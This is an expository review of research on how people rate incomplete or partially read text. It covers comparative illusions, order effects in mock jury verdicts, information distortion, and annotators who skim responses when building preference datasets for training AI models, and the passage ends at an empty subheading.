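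The sentence could still be completed sensibly at any point before the period. After "than I" it could continue "expected," and after "than I have" it could end with "cousins," which would compare two numbers again. A reader is therefore right to approve of these words as a prefix but wrong to approve of them as a finished sentence.

The strength of the illusion varies. Wellwood and colleagues asked 64 people to rate sentences from 1 to 7, and the illusions averaged 3.33, compared with 5.82 for sensible controls. Ratings of the sentences most like the Russia example, with endings such as "than the boy did," were spread fairly evenly over the whole scale. The illusion seems stronger when the ending uses "I." In *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025) found that 494 people rated "than I have" sentences about as natural as controls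 like "Many students have been to Russia more than I have." That control is clumsy, so its rating is easier to match. Sentences ending in "than the teacher has" scored far below their matching control.

To learn what people take such sentences to mean, Zhang and colleagues asked 199 participants to repair them with as few changes as possible. At least half of the repairs compared how *often* people had done something, as in "Students have been to Russia more than I have." The next largest group compared how *many* people had done it. The third most common response was to change nothing, although the instructions described every sentence as unnatural. The instructions also pointed out that "more" can compare frequencies or numbers, which may have steered people toward those two repairs. *Acceptable Ungrammatical Sentences, Unacceptable Grammatical Sentences* (Leivada and Westergaard, 2020)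 reports another common interpretation, that more people than just the speaker have been to Russia.

Zhang and colleagues argue that readers treat the printed sentence as a possibly garbled version of what the writer meant, and work backward:

$$P(\text{meant} \mid \text{read}) \propto P(\text{meant}) \times P(\text{read} \mid \text{meant})$$

If a writer is equally likely to mean "how often" or "how many," but a slip is four times as likely to turn the first message into the sentence on the page, the reader should give "how often" a probability of 80%. The theory predicts that a sentence will sound better if a smaller slip could have produced it. The data partly support this: the more words people had to change to repair a sentence, the further its rating fell below the control's, with a correlation of 0.49. If the theory is right, people who approve of the Russia sentence are approving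 of the message they inferred rather than the sentence as written.

The linguist Tim Hunter, quoted by Leivada and Westergaard, suspects that readers never find a meaning. They start looking for one, get close enough to feel sure that it exists, and say yes, but can't explain what the sentence means if asked. Leivada and Westergaard reply that people may have had a meaning in mind and noticed the problem only when they tried to put it into words. The editing task shows that most people can produce a meaning when they have to, but not that they have one when they give a rating. Hunter's explanation would be a problem for prefix labels, because raters can always assume that an unfinished answer will go on to make a point.

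### Whether time or instructions help

Perhaps people accept these sentences because they answer too quickly. Another illusion offers a way to test this. In "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack," the clinic hired the nurse, the nurse admitted the patient and the patient met Jack. Without "admitted," the sentence is missing a verb, but many readers don't notice. In earlier German experiments, people read such sentences one word at a time and had two seconds to judge them. They often accepted about half of those missing a verb, and about three-quarters when the remaining verb could belong to either of two clauses.

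Häussler and Bader (2015), in *An interference account of the missing-VP effect*, gave one set of these sentences to 24 students on paper, with no time limit. The students accepted 81% of the complete sentences and 33% to 41% of those without the middle verb, somewhat fewer than people had accepted under time pressure. Largely the same types of sentence fooled people most in both experiments. The students rejected 90% of sentences in which the main clause had lost its verb, possibly because people remember the opening clause best. They could also reread the sentences, so the extra time may not explain all of the improvement.

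Changing the question had a less uniform effect. Langsford, Stephens and colleagues (2019), in *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments*, had 189 people rate one set of sentences for how natural they sounded and another for whether they followed the rules of English, even if they made no sense. These are the average ratings, from 0 to 5:

| Sentence type | Sounds natural | Follows the rules |
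|---|---|---|
| Comparative illusion | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Sensible comparison | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Agreement errors, as in "The key to the cabinets are …" | 2.9–3.0 | 2.1–2.4 |
| Complete sentence like the one about the patient | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| The same without its middle verb | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Telling people to look for broken rules made them rate agreement errors more harshly, but it didn't help them tell comparative illusions from sensible comparisons. Ratings of both rose by 0.3 points. Under both instructions, people also preferred the sentence with the missing verb to the complete one.

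The wording raised some ratings and lowered others, so adding a constant would not convert one kind of rating into the other. But the ranking of sentence types was similar under both instructions. Langsford and colleagues could not rule out that people relied on the same impression of the sentence both times and were more careful when the question was about rules. The answer scales may also explain part of the change, because raters marked how acceptable a sentence was on one and how confident they were on the other. If prefix ratings behave the same way, raters asked to predict the finished answer may give a more cautious version of their opinion of the text so far.

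### Readers on the lookout

The stops-making-sense task may make people read more critically. Boland and colleagues didn't ask for a decision at every word, but the "no" key was always available, and their students read more slowly than people usually do when they control the pace. The researchers concede that the task may have led the students to interpret the sentences sooner. The task doesn't prevent all early mistakes, since the same laboratory had found garden-path errors with it.

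Singh, Fedorenko and colleagues (2014) found the difference between the two kinds of reading by accident in *Accommodating presuppositions is inappropriate in implausible contexts*. In their stories, somebody goes to a circus and argues with either "a bouncer" or "the bouncer." "The bouncer" is odder because it presupposes that the circus has one. A pilot study that only measured reading times found no difference between the phrases. When the researchers added the stops-making-sense question, readers found "the bouncer" less sensible than "a bouncer" at the circus, but not at a nightclub, where people expect a bouncer. The question may have revealed a reaction that reading times were not sensitive enough to show, or it may have prompted people to object to something they would otherwise have let pass.

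Paid raters are also watching for problems, so in this respect they are probably more like Boland and colleagues' students than like ordinary readers. They should quickly catch a local failure, where one word clashes with what came just before. The experiments give less reason to expect the same speed with a false claim or the first error in a solution, because a rater may need outside knowledge to recognize it. Extra vigilance would not help a rater think of the ending that makes an odd beginning reasonable, and it could make a premature "no" more likely.

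## Verdicts given halfway through the evidence

A rater who gives half a response 8 out of 10 has stated an opinion before reading the rest. Psychologists have studied a similar situation with mock trials, in which people read evidence for and against a defendant and sometimes give a verdict partway through. The aim is to learn whether stating an interim judgment changes the final one, and whether early or late evidence counts for more. A *primacy effect* is an excessive influence of early material, and a *recency effect* is an excessive influence of late material. Either one is an error in a trial, because the order in which lawyers present the facts has no bearing on guilt.

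### A belief that moves with each item

The best-known theory of these effects is the *belief-adjustment model*, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. It treats a belief as a number between 0 and 1 that changes with each new item:

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\,\big(s(x_k) - R\big)$$

Here $S_{k-1}$ is the old belief, $s(x_k)$ is the value of the new item, $R$ is the reference point the person compares it with, and $w_k$ is a weight that depends on the old belief. When people treat each item as evidence for or against a claim, $R$ is 0, supporting items have positive values and opposing items have negative ones. In the simplest version, $w_k$ equals $S_{k-1}$ for an opposing item and $1 - S_{k-1}$ for a supporting one. So the larger a belief is, the more bad news lowers it and the less good news raises it, as Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) explain in *Information Sequence, Response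 Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*.

Suppose a rater starts with a belief of 0.5 that a response is good. One passage counts in its favor with a strength of 0.6, and another counts against it with the same strength.

| Order | After the first passage | After the second passage |
|---|---|---|
| Good, then bad | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Bad, then good | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

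A rater who approves anything above 0.5 will reject the response in the first case and approve it in the second. Bayes' rule gives 0.5 in both cases. Evidence that raises a belief from 0.5 to 0.8 is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and equally strong opposing evidence cancels it exactly. The rater in the model updates correctly on the first piece of evidence but too much on the second.

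With these weights, the gap between the two orders is the product of the two strengths, here 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, whatever the starting belief. Halving both strengths shrinks the gap to 0.09, and two passages that point the same way leave no gap. Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993), in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, confirmed part of this. They found recency effects with conflicting evidence, and larger ones when the items were further apart in value. Training people to assess the evidence did not remove the effect. But the distance between the items also mattered when both pointed the same way, which the model does not predict.

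The calculation assumes that people update after every item. Someone who judges only once, at the end, may form an impression from the first items and adjust it once for all the others. If that adjustment is too small, the result is primacy. For short and simple tasks, the model predicts recency in step-by-step judgments and primacy in a single final one. For complex material such as a trial, it predicts recency either way, because keeping everything in mind until the end takes too much effort and people update as they go even when nobody asks them to. If raters of long responses also update as they go, asking them for a prefix label should change little.

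### A leaning after half the evidence

Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, told mock jurors about Hans H., whose employer accused him of stealing money from the company safe. An eyewitness had identified him, and few people knew the access code. In his favor, someone had seen him shortly afterward in a place that was hard to reach that quickly. Participants saw each piece of evidence once and could not go back. Halfway through the evidence, the researchers had some of them say which verdict they leaned toward "based on the available evidence," and told them they could still change their minds.

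In the first experiment, 221 people read either the incriminating evidence first or a mixture throughout. Those who read the incriminating evidence first, and so finished with the exonerating evidence, estimated the probability of guilt about 12 percentage points lower. They also convicted less often, though chance could explain that difference. The second experiment, with 332 people, added a group that read the exonerating evidence first. These are the figures for the participants who had to state a leaning:

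| First half of the evidence | Leaned toward guilty at halfway | Final estimate of the probability of guilt | Final verdict of guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 60.5% | 53.3% | 32.6% |
| Mixed | 26.7% | 59.5% | 45.0% |
| Exonerating | 11.9% | 64.1% | 57.6% |

People who saw the incriminating evidence first were the most inclined to convict at halfway but the least likely to convict at the end. According to the study's regression, guilty verdicts among people who stated a leaning at halfway rose from 33% when the incriminating evidence came first to 58% when it came last. Among people who never stated one, they rose from 28% to 55%. In neither experiment did the size of this recency effect depend significantly on whether people had stated a leaning.

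Engel and colleagues conclude that people correct for the bias in their provisional verdicts, and that courts need not worry about judges who form one. The data don't fully support this. The belief-adjustment model produces the same reversal without any attempt at correction, as when 0.8 falls to 0.32. The experiment was also too small to show that asking people which way they lean makes no difference. Order changed the estimated probability of guilt by 15 points without the question and by 11 points with it, and the margin of error on that 4-point difference is plus or minus about 14 points. Stating a leaning could therefore have eliminated the recency effect, or made it much larger, without the experiment detecting the change.

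People who leaned toward guilty ended up with estimates 24 points higher than others who had read the evidence in the same order. Stating the leaning may not have raised their estimates, since a juror who trusts eyewitnesses will be harsher both midway and at the end. The leaning question also asked what the evidence so far supported, so it was about current quality rather than a forecast. A juror could honestly lean toward guilty while expecting the defense to be persuasive.

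In a Polish experiment, giving an interim judgment systematically influenced people's final judgments. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) describes how 120 people, including judges, prosecutors and defense attorneys, rated guilt from 1 to 10 in six simplified real cases. Some gave one rating at the end, while others also gave one after the first half. The ratings showed a strong recency effect, meaning that later evidence counted for more. In earlier experiments with invented advertisements, people who had rated the first of two contrasting advertisements rated the second more extremely. If the same thing happens with trials, an interim rating gives the later evidence more influence. The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and both showed order effects, though GPT-5.2's were weaker, so replacing human raters with a language model does not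 automatically avoid the problem.

An interim judgment had the opposite effect in much simpler tasks. Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2021), in *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, analyzed experiments in which people estimated the average direction of two clouds of moving dots, or the average of 16 numbers. Halfway through, a cue told them either to make a choice about the first half (for example, whether its average was above or below 50) or just to press a button. Because the cue came after the first half, people could not have attended to that half differently. They gave the later evidence more weight than the earlier evidence after just pressing the button, but less after making a choice. This design improves on the mock trials because equal weights are known to be correct and everyone pauses, so the pause cannot explain the difference. However, watching dots for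 under a second is very different from reading an argument.

### Judging after every piece

How often people judge may matter more than whether they judge at all. *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (Qiao and Lagnado, 2025) used a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English mother wrongly convicted of killing her two baby sons. The 159 participants read four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defense evidence, with either side's evidence first. One group estimated the probability of guilt and gave a verdict after every piece. The other group read the evidence in two sets of four and gave a judgment after each set. The second group's timing is closest to that of a rater who labels a prefix and then the completion.

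The people who judged every piece showed a clear recency effect. Their final estimates averaged 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defense did. Those who judged only twice showed no significant effect of order. In a second experiment, 93 people judged the first four pieces one at a time and the last four together. The averages were 61% and 55%. That difference could easily be chance, but with fewer than 50 people in each order, a real difference of 10 points could also look like chance. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency depends on judging the *last* part of the evidence step by step.

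However, only the people who judged every piece saw the pieces one at a time, so the recency effect may come from the presentation rather than the judging. The results from the Hans H. case also suggest this, since those jurors showed recency after giving one interim judgment or none. Raters who can see the whole response and scroll back may therefore show less recency than people who receive the text in installments.

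*The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* (2022) suggests why frequent judging might matter. If people give too little weight to their existing belief at each update, older evidence loses influence with every judgment. Someone who keeps 80% of a belief, measured in log odds, at each update has only 41% of it left after four. This explanation fits the first experiment better than the second, where it would predict nearly as much recency as judging every piece.

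Qiao and Lagnado also asked how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent, then used Bayes' rule to calculate what each person should believe. The people who judged every piece stayed close to the calculated values. This is odd, because Bayes' rule produces no order effect when each piece has a fixed strength. Either they gave the same evidence a different strength depending on when they read it, or many small errors added up. A rater could make each update sensibly, given how strong they think the evidence is, and still reach a verdict that depends on the order.

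### When a first impression changes what follows

Another group of experiments found primacy, even though people gave an updated opinion after every item. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007), in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*, asked 118 undergraduates to imagine spending a gift of $150 on a handheld organizer. The students read six descriptions of it. Some read an attractive list of functions first and a price of about $199 fifth, and others read these two in the reverse order. The remaining four descriptions were neutral. After each description, the students rated from 1 to 9 how appealing that information alone made the organizer, and said whether buying or not buying was "leading right now."

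The same four neutral descriptions scored 6.06 on average after the functions and 4.86 after the price, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. The price, a drawback, scored 4.06 when it came first and 5.02, almost exactly neutral, when it came fifth. Of those who read about the functions first, 48% said they would buy the organizer, compared with 22% of those who read the price first. Psychologists call this *information distortion*. Early material changes how people interpret later material, which affects the final decision even if they give the later material its full weight.

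A second study had 54 undergraduates assess scholarship candidates. Those who leaned toward an award after the first item rated the later items 1.3 to 1.8 points higher than those who leaned against one. This evidence is weaker because the leanings weren't randomly assigned, and a generous rater will give high scores throughout. The third study again used random assignment, this time with 102 business students and a lottery with a 2.5% chance of winning $200. Students rated the value of the $200 at 5.14 out of 9 when they read about it first and at 4.19 when they learned the odds first.

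People may distort what they read next because researchers have made them commit to an opinion. Bond and colleagues tested this by repeating the lottery study with 51 students, without asking them questions as they read. The students said how many columns of single-digit numbers they would add up in exchange for a ticket. They offered 45.5 columns when they read about the prize first and 26.2 when they read about the small chance of winning first. Early information can therefore carry extra weight even when people don't state an opinion partway through, although this version did not measure the distortion itself.

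Commitment to an early verdict may still make the distortion worse. *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion* (Russo, 2018) reviews evidence that distortion grows as people become more committed to the option they favor, and that it affects auditors and physicians as well as students. People's estimates of their own distortion have almost no correlation with the measured amount, so asking raters whether an early label influenced them would reveal little. Paying people for accuracy increased the distortion, but it nearly disappeared when people had evaluated the items beforehand, outside the decision. Warnings do not reliably help. *Diverging Decisions?* (2025), a study of jury procedures, describes mock jurors who distorted evidence even after being warned against it.

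The rating scale may matter too. In *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* (Nurek and Kostopoulou, 2016), 50 family physicians thought aloud while choosing between two diagnoses. Half rated each symptom on a single scale from one diagnosis to the other, and half rated its support for each diagnosis separately. The two groups differed in how much they talked down the diagnosis they favored less. Choosing the better of two prefixes resembles using the single scale, while rating each prefix separately resembles using the two separate scales, so the choice of format could change how raters read what comes next.

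### How both effects can be real

Distortion can be added to the model's example. Suppose the rater who has reached 0.8 reads the bad passage too charitably, and the rater who has dropped to 0.2 reads the good passage too harshly by the same amount. If both perceive a strength of 0.5 instead of 0.6, they finish at 0.40 and 0.60, so the later passage still has more influence. At a perceived strength of 0.375, both finish at 0.5 and order no longer matters. Below that, the first passage has more influence. Bond and colleagues offer a similar reconciliation, in which people may give the latest item extra weight but have already distorted its meaning.

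The balance should then depend on how freely the later material can be interpreted. Four of the six descriptions of the organizer were neutral, so they did little to contradict a first impression. The evidence about Hans H. was much harder to reinterpret, because each side's case bore directly on whether he took the money. Even so, the jurors in his case showed some distortion. Engel and colleagues had them rate similar pieces of evidence in everyday settings before the case and again after the verdict, and the ratings moved toward the verdict by 4% to 5% of the scale. The study also found a recency effect.

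Bond and colleagues also mention a study in which trained raters assessed a job candidate from two work samples that contradicted each other on every quality being scored. The later sample had more influence. Bond and colleagues suggest that distortion weakens when new information directly opposes old information about the same attribute. Nobody has tested that explanation on model responses, but it might plausibly apply. A confident opening explanation will probably make raters judge vague elaboration after it more favorably, but if the response continues with code that plainly doesn't run, they may give the opening too little weight.

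### A prefix label, then a completion label

Suppose a response has a strong first half and a weak second half. One rater labels the first half and then the full response, while another labels only the full response. If both keep a running score, as the belief-adjustment model assumes for complex material, they should give the full response the same low rating. If the second rater weighs the two halves together, the first should give a lower rating, because labeling the first half separately makes the weak half a separate piece of negative evidence.

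Distortion would make the first rater more lenient, because that rater commits to a good opinion before reading the weak half. The experiments with dots and numbers give a simpler reason to expect leniency, which is that people give less weight to whatever they see after making a choice. Qiao and Lagnado's results suggest that a single label at halfway may do little harm, while a label after every paragraph could give the last paragraphs too much weight.

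Prefix labels will look less stable than they should if raters overreact to endings, and more stable if raters interpret endings to fit the labels they have already given, partly because the second label repeats the first. Besides raters who see only the completion, a study could include a group that pauses after the prefix and presses a button without judging anything, as Talluri and colleagues' participants did. This would separate the effect of stating a judgment from the effect of pausing.

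The large reversals in the Hans H. case are unlikely to carry over to model responses, because the researchers deliberately made each half of the evidence one-sided. The two halves of a response come from the same writer and are usually closer in quality. More importantly, trial evidence concerns an event that has already happened, whereas the second half of a response is part of what the rater is judging. A wrong final answer can spoil a good derivation, so a rater may be right to give it more weight than the opening.

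## Annotators who choose between responses without reading to the end

Annotators who are asked to compare two finished responses may read only the beginning of each. If an annotator stops after sixty words of each response, the choice is effectively a prefix label, but anyone who uses the dataset will assume it is a judgment of the whole text. Preference datasets normally contain only the choices, so nobody can tell from them how common this is. Two recent studies recorded how people read as well as what they chose.

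### Reading through a small window

For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues built a web page that blurs text until the mouse pointer passes over it. People read by moving the pointer along each line, and the page records how long the pointer stays on each word. The researchers recruited 300 people online and asked each of them to read ten pairs of responses carefully and choose the more helpful response in each pair. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs, which came from Helpful-Harmless, a dataset of chatbot conversations from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers named the resulting dataset PreferRead.

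Annotators rarely skipped words near the start of a response and skipped more as it went on. On average they skipped 21.71 words of the response they rejected and 15.63 words of the one they chose. Responses averaged between 130 and 142 words, so annotators skipped roughly one word in six of the rejected response and one in nine of the chosen one. De Langis and colleagues conclude that annotators often decide before they finish reading, and suggest that annotators recognize the worse response early and stop reading it.

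Re-reading could explain part of the difference. Annotators returned to the response they chose in 38.4% of cases and to the one they rejected in 25.4%. On a second visit, the pointer may pass over words it missed the first time, so the chosen response could have fewer skipped words even if annotators had read equally far into both before deciding. Stopping early may also cause a rejection rather than result from one, because the annotator misses anything good in the rest of the response.

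The averages don't show how many labels are based on only the first part of a response. If a third of annotators stopped halfway through a 130-word response and the others read every word, they would skip about 22 words on average, the same as if everyone skipped the last sixth. Some labels in PreferRead probably depend mostly on the first part of a response, but they could be a small minority.

### Reading less did not go with disagreeing more

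Krippendorff's alpha for the choices was 0.25. With two answers that are about equally common, two annotators would pick the same response around 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Annotators who disagreed read about as much as those who agreed, which suggests that unread text did not cause much of the disagreement. De Langis and colleagues measured *coverage*, the share of words on which the pointer rested for at least 160 milliseconds. It averaged 0.58 for annotators who agreed with each other and 0.57 for those who disagreed.

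This result is weaker evidence for partial reading than it seems. Somebody who reads every word of the first 58% and then stops can have the same coverage as somebody who skims to the end. Even careful readers pass quickly over words such as "the," so their coverage would not reach 1. Low coverage can also result from carelessness or an easy choice, as de Langis and colleagues point out. Carelessness should reduce agreement and easy choices should increase it, so the two effects could cancel out.

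Partial reading can also make annotators agree on the worse response. Suppose a response clearly explains how to take a medicine but gives a dangerous dose in its last sentence. Two annotators who stop before that sentence may both prefer this response.

Other reading habits did correlate with agreement. Annotators who agreed were more likely to have re-read something. Those who disagreed switched more often between the two responses and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for those who agreed. The difficulty of judging some pairs probably causes both the hesitation and the disagreement.

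Even if annotators who stopped early had chosen as well as everyone else, this would not show that a rater can judge any prefix, because the annotators picked their own stopping points. They could read on when they were unsure, and the blurred text showed them how much was left. A rater who receives only the first fifty tokens can't read on or see how much is left. Good choices by the annotators would show that they can tell when they have read enough, which may be two sentences for one pair and the full text for another.

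Mouse tracking may have changed how people read, too. In a pilot survey with 68 responses, 20 people mentioned it. Seven disliked it because it slowed them down, while eight liked it, some because the small window helped them concentrate. People have more reason to stop reading when it takes more effort, so annotators who work with ordinary text may skip less. They may also glance at the end of a response for its final answer before reading the middle, which the blurred page prevents.

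A laboratory eye tracker avoids this problem, but participants have to come in, which limits their number. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used one with 24 people and also found different reading patterns for preferred and rejected responses. Their procedure also differed in showing the responses on separate screens and asking for a rating of each before the final choice. This might matter because participants committed to an opinion of the first response before seeing the second.

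### Where 59 workers looked

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded people reading unblurred text. Their dataset, IFLLM, covers 1,336 tasks completed by 59 workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. In each task, a worker picked a topic, asked at least three questions about it and judged the answers. In 695 tasks, two models answered side by side, and in the other 641, workers saw one answer at a time. About ten times a second, software recorded the mouse's position and estimated from the worker's webcam where they were looking.

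In medium and long responses, workers spent most of their time on the early part. In short responses, they reached the end quickly and reread, and a large share of their gaze fell near the end. Layout also affected where they looked. They concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand response, but on the end of the first line and the beginnings of the next few lines in the left-hand one. Some workers read steadily to the end, some read up to a certain point and then turned back, and some barely read the response at all.

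Chang and colleagues then trained a model to predict which of two responses a worker preferred. It was right 64% of the time when it used the gaze and mouse records, compared with about 55% for models that used only the text. The further a worker had read into a response, the more likely the model was to predict that the worker preferred it, though the effect leveled off when the worker had read very little or a great deal.

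Both studies found that people give less attention to the later parts of longer responses and read more of the response they prefer. However, de Langis and colleagues counted skipped words, while Chang and colleagues measured how much time workers spent on each part. A worker who studies the opening and then reads the rest quickly has still read all of it. The results for short responses are harder to compare because de Langis and colleagues did not separate responses by length. A worker who looks at the last line while deciding would produce the pattern in IFLLM even if they skipped as many words as the people in PreferRead.

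De Langis and colleagues decided against webcams because they track the small eye movements of reading unreliably. IFLLM's webcam data are therefore more trustworthy about which part of a response people looked at than about which word. Mouse and gaze positions in IFLLM were only weakly correlated for short responses, but this doesn't count against PreferRead, whose participants had to move the mouse to read.

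Reward models can often predict preference labels from the first part of a response, and this may be partly because some annotators decide from the opening. Neither study tests this explanation, and an obvious alternative is that responses that start well usually end well.

### How often people repeat their own choices

People change their minds even about finished responses, so if a rater prefers prefix A and later prefers the completion of B, the missing text may not be the reason. Researchers have to compare how often preferences change after raters see the full text with how often they change when raters judge the same finished responses twice.

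*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had people choose again after three days, and they made the same choice 68% of the time. They were more consistent when their first preference had been strong. They again chose a response they had called "much better" in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) for one they had called "slightly better." The researchers therefore tested their reward model only on the stronger preferences.

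With 75 comparisons, the margin of error on the 68% is about 11 percentage points either way, and the 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance. Participants could also answer "about the same," and doing so on the repeat counted as a failure to choose the same side, so some of the 24 failures may not have been reversals. On the other hand, the researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially, and people might be less consistent on ordinary pairs.

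The table compares this with agreement between different people about finished responses.

| Who is compared | Same choice |
|---|---|
| The same person after three days, in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 68% |
| Two annotators in PreferRead (estimated from alpha) | about 63% |
| Anthropic's researchers and the original Helpful-Harmless annotators | 63% |
| PreferRead annotators and the original labels | 59% |

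The 68% could come about in different ways. Suppose that people have a favorite in every pair but pick it with probability $p$ on each occasion. They then repeat their choice with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

which is 68% when $p$ is 80%. They would also repeat 68% of their choices if they had firm preferences about 36% of the pairs and flipped a coin for the others. (Both calculations ignore ties.) A third session would not settle the question, because either way people would give the same answer all three times for 52% of pairs.

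Suppose a rater can always tell from two prefixes which completion they will favor. If raters have a weak preference on every pair, this rater's prefix label will match their later completion label 80% of the time. If raters have firm preferences on some pairs and none on the rest, the labels will match 68% of the time. Even perfect prefix judgments would therefore appear wrong in 20–32% of cases, because the completion labels are unstable. If a study found a 60% match, the missing text could not account for all of the other 40%.

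The three-day figure isn't the right baseline for every study. Raters who judge a prefix and finish reading the response a minute later will remember their first answer, which may or may not influence them, as with the mock jurors who stated a leaning halfway through a case. The best comparison would be a group that labels the finished responses twice, with the same interval between the two labels.

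Some judgments are much more stable than preferences. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated some of the same pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. Their ratings hardly changed. This suggests that people can judge model responses consistently when the question has a reasonably definite answer, and that carelessness alone doesn't explain the 68%.

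The distinction also affects how developers check the quality of annotators' work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes giving annotators some items twice and judging the annotators by how often they agree with themselves, assuming that committed annotators will seldom contradict an earlier label. But if people reverse or drop about four in ten of their slight preferences, this check will penalize honest annotators who receive close pairs. The problem would probably be worse with prefixes, since many pairs of prefixes are close.

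### When different people disagree for good reasons

Annotators often disagree even on finished responses, and most of that disagreement isn't error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Weighted kappas, which weight large disagreements more heavily than small ones, were 0.27 and 0.39.

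The researchers then looked for causes in samples of these disagreements, allowing more than one cause for each. Length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, because some people wanted more detail than others. Unclear prompts contributed to about a fifth of the cases in each dataset, and errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24% respectively.

Raters who see only a prefix can't tell how long the response will be, and they may not see whether it turns into a list. Raters can disagree about both, so hiding them might make raters of prefixes agree with each other more than raters of full responses do. That agreement would be a reason for caution, since it would partly come from not knowing things that people care about.

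### Opinions that people form when asked

Someone who gives different answers on different days may never have had a preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many preference labels don't record a preference the annotator already had. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains models on such labels.) The paper draws on two older ideas. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that many survey respondents gave nearly random answers when asked the same question again. Such answers are called *non-attitudes*, because people give them without having an opinion. Psychologists later found that people also *construct* preferences when asked for them, using whatever considerations come to mind.

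Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, in which the same person scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average gap was 35 points. One annotator gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could reasonably consider that answer either balanced or evasive. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

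These cases show that large reversals happen but not how often, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification is also partly circular, because it counts every inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude on the assumption that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. The paper's broader figure is that 136 of 683 pairs of ratings of near-identical prompts differed by at least 15 points. But in 70 of those 136 pairs the responses were different, so the difference in ratings may have been justified.

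The paper's test of inconsistent annotators uses another dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful various prompts were. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency indirectly. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated for each annotator $a$ and theme $t$:

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of } a\text{'s ratings in a random group of the same size}}$$

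A value well below 1 means the annotator rates prompts on the same theme more similarly than prompts in general. A value near 1 means the theme makes no difference.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The researchers also simulated panels of five annotators who decided by majority whether a prompt was harmful. Removing the less consistent annotators changed the verdict for 18.6% of the prompts. The researchers conclude that inconsistency pushes the result in one direction, so it does not fully average out with more raters.

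However, this measure can count good judgment as inconsistency. Suppose an annotator gives 10 to a question about how a school records grades and 90 to a request for its pupils' personal details. The ratings vary widely within the theme of privacy, but for a good reason. An annotator who rates everything about privacy at 80 gets a perfect score. Panels of only the less consistent annotators also changed the verdict on 11 prompts, compared with 17 for panels of the more consistent ones, so some of the changes may come from choosing different small panels. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would produce better reward models.

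Their more direct test used three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The percentage is uncertain because there were only three pairs and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. Still, it suggests that where a researcher cuts a response could affect its rating for reasons unrelated to its quality. Annotators may rate a prefix that ends on an alarming phrase differently from one that ends a few words earlier.

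### Explaining a choice nobody made

People can also explain preferences they never expressed. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 participants choose between pairs of responses from the Helpful-Harmless dataset and then explain some of their choices. In four of the twenty comparisons, the next page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. Participants did not point out the swap in 91% of the 200 cases. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other response, which says that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised its accurate information.

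This doesn't mean that 91% of the choices were arbitrary. Wu never asked participants to choose again, and the page showed only one response, without its identifying letter, so they had to remember what they had read. Some may also have noticed a swap without objecting. Some gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and 40% showed some awareness of the swaps during the task or in a questionnaire afterward. However, participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, not much better than chance.

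The experiment shows that the reasons people give after choosing are poor evidence of why they chose. Researchers therefore shouldn't rely on asking raters afterward whether they judged a prefix by how it reads or by how it will probably end. They could instead test whether different instructions produce different ratings.

Repeating the comparison would not show how raters understood the question either. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that annotators who always take "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently from one day to the next, even if the researchers meant something else.

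## Ratings of cut-off answers and of translations as they appear

In two other cases, people judged text whose ending did not exist yet, unlike annotators who stop reading early but could have read on. Some labeled answers that a length limit had cut off, and others rated subtitles while a translation system was still producing them.

### Answers that stop in the middle

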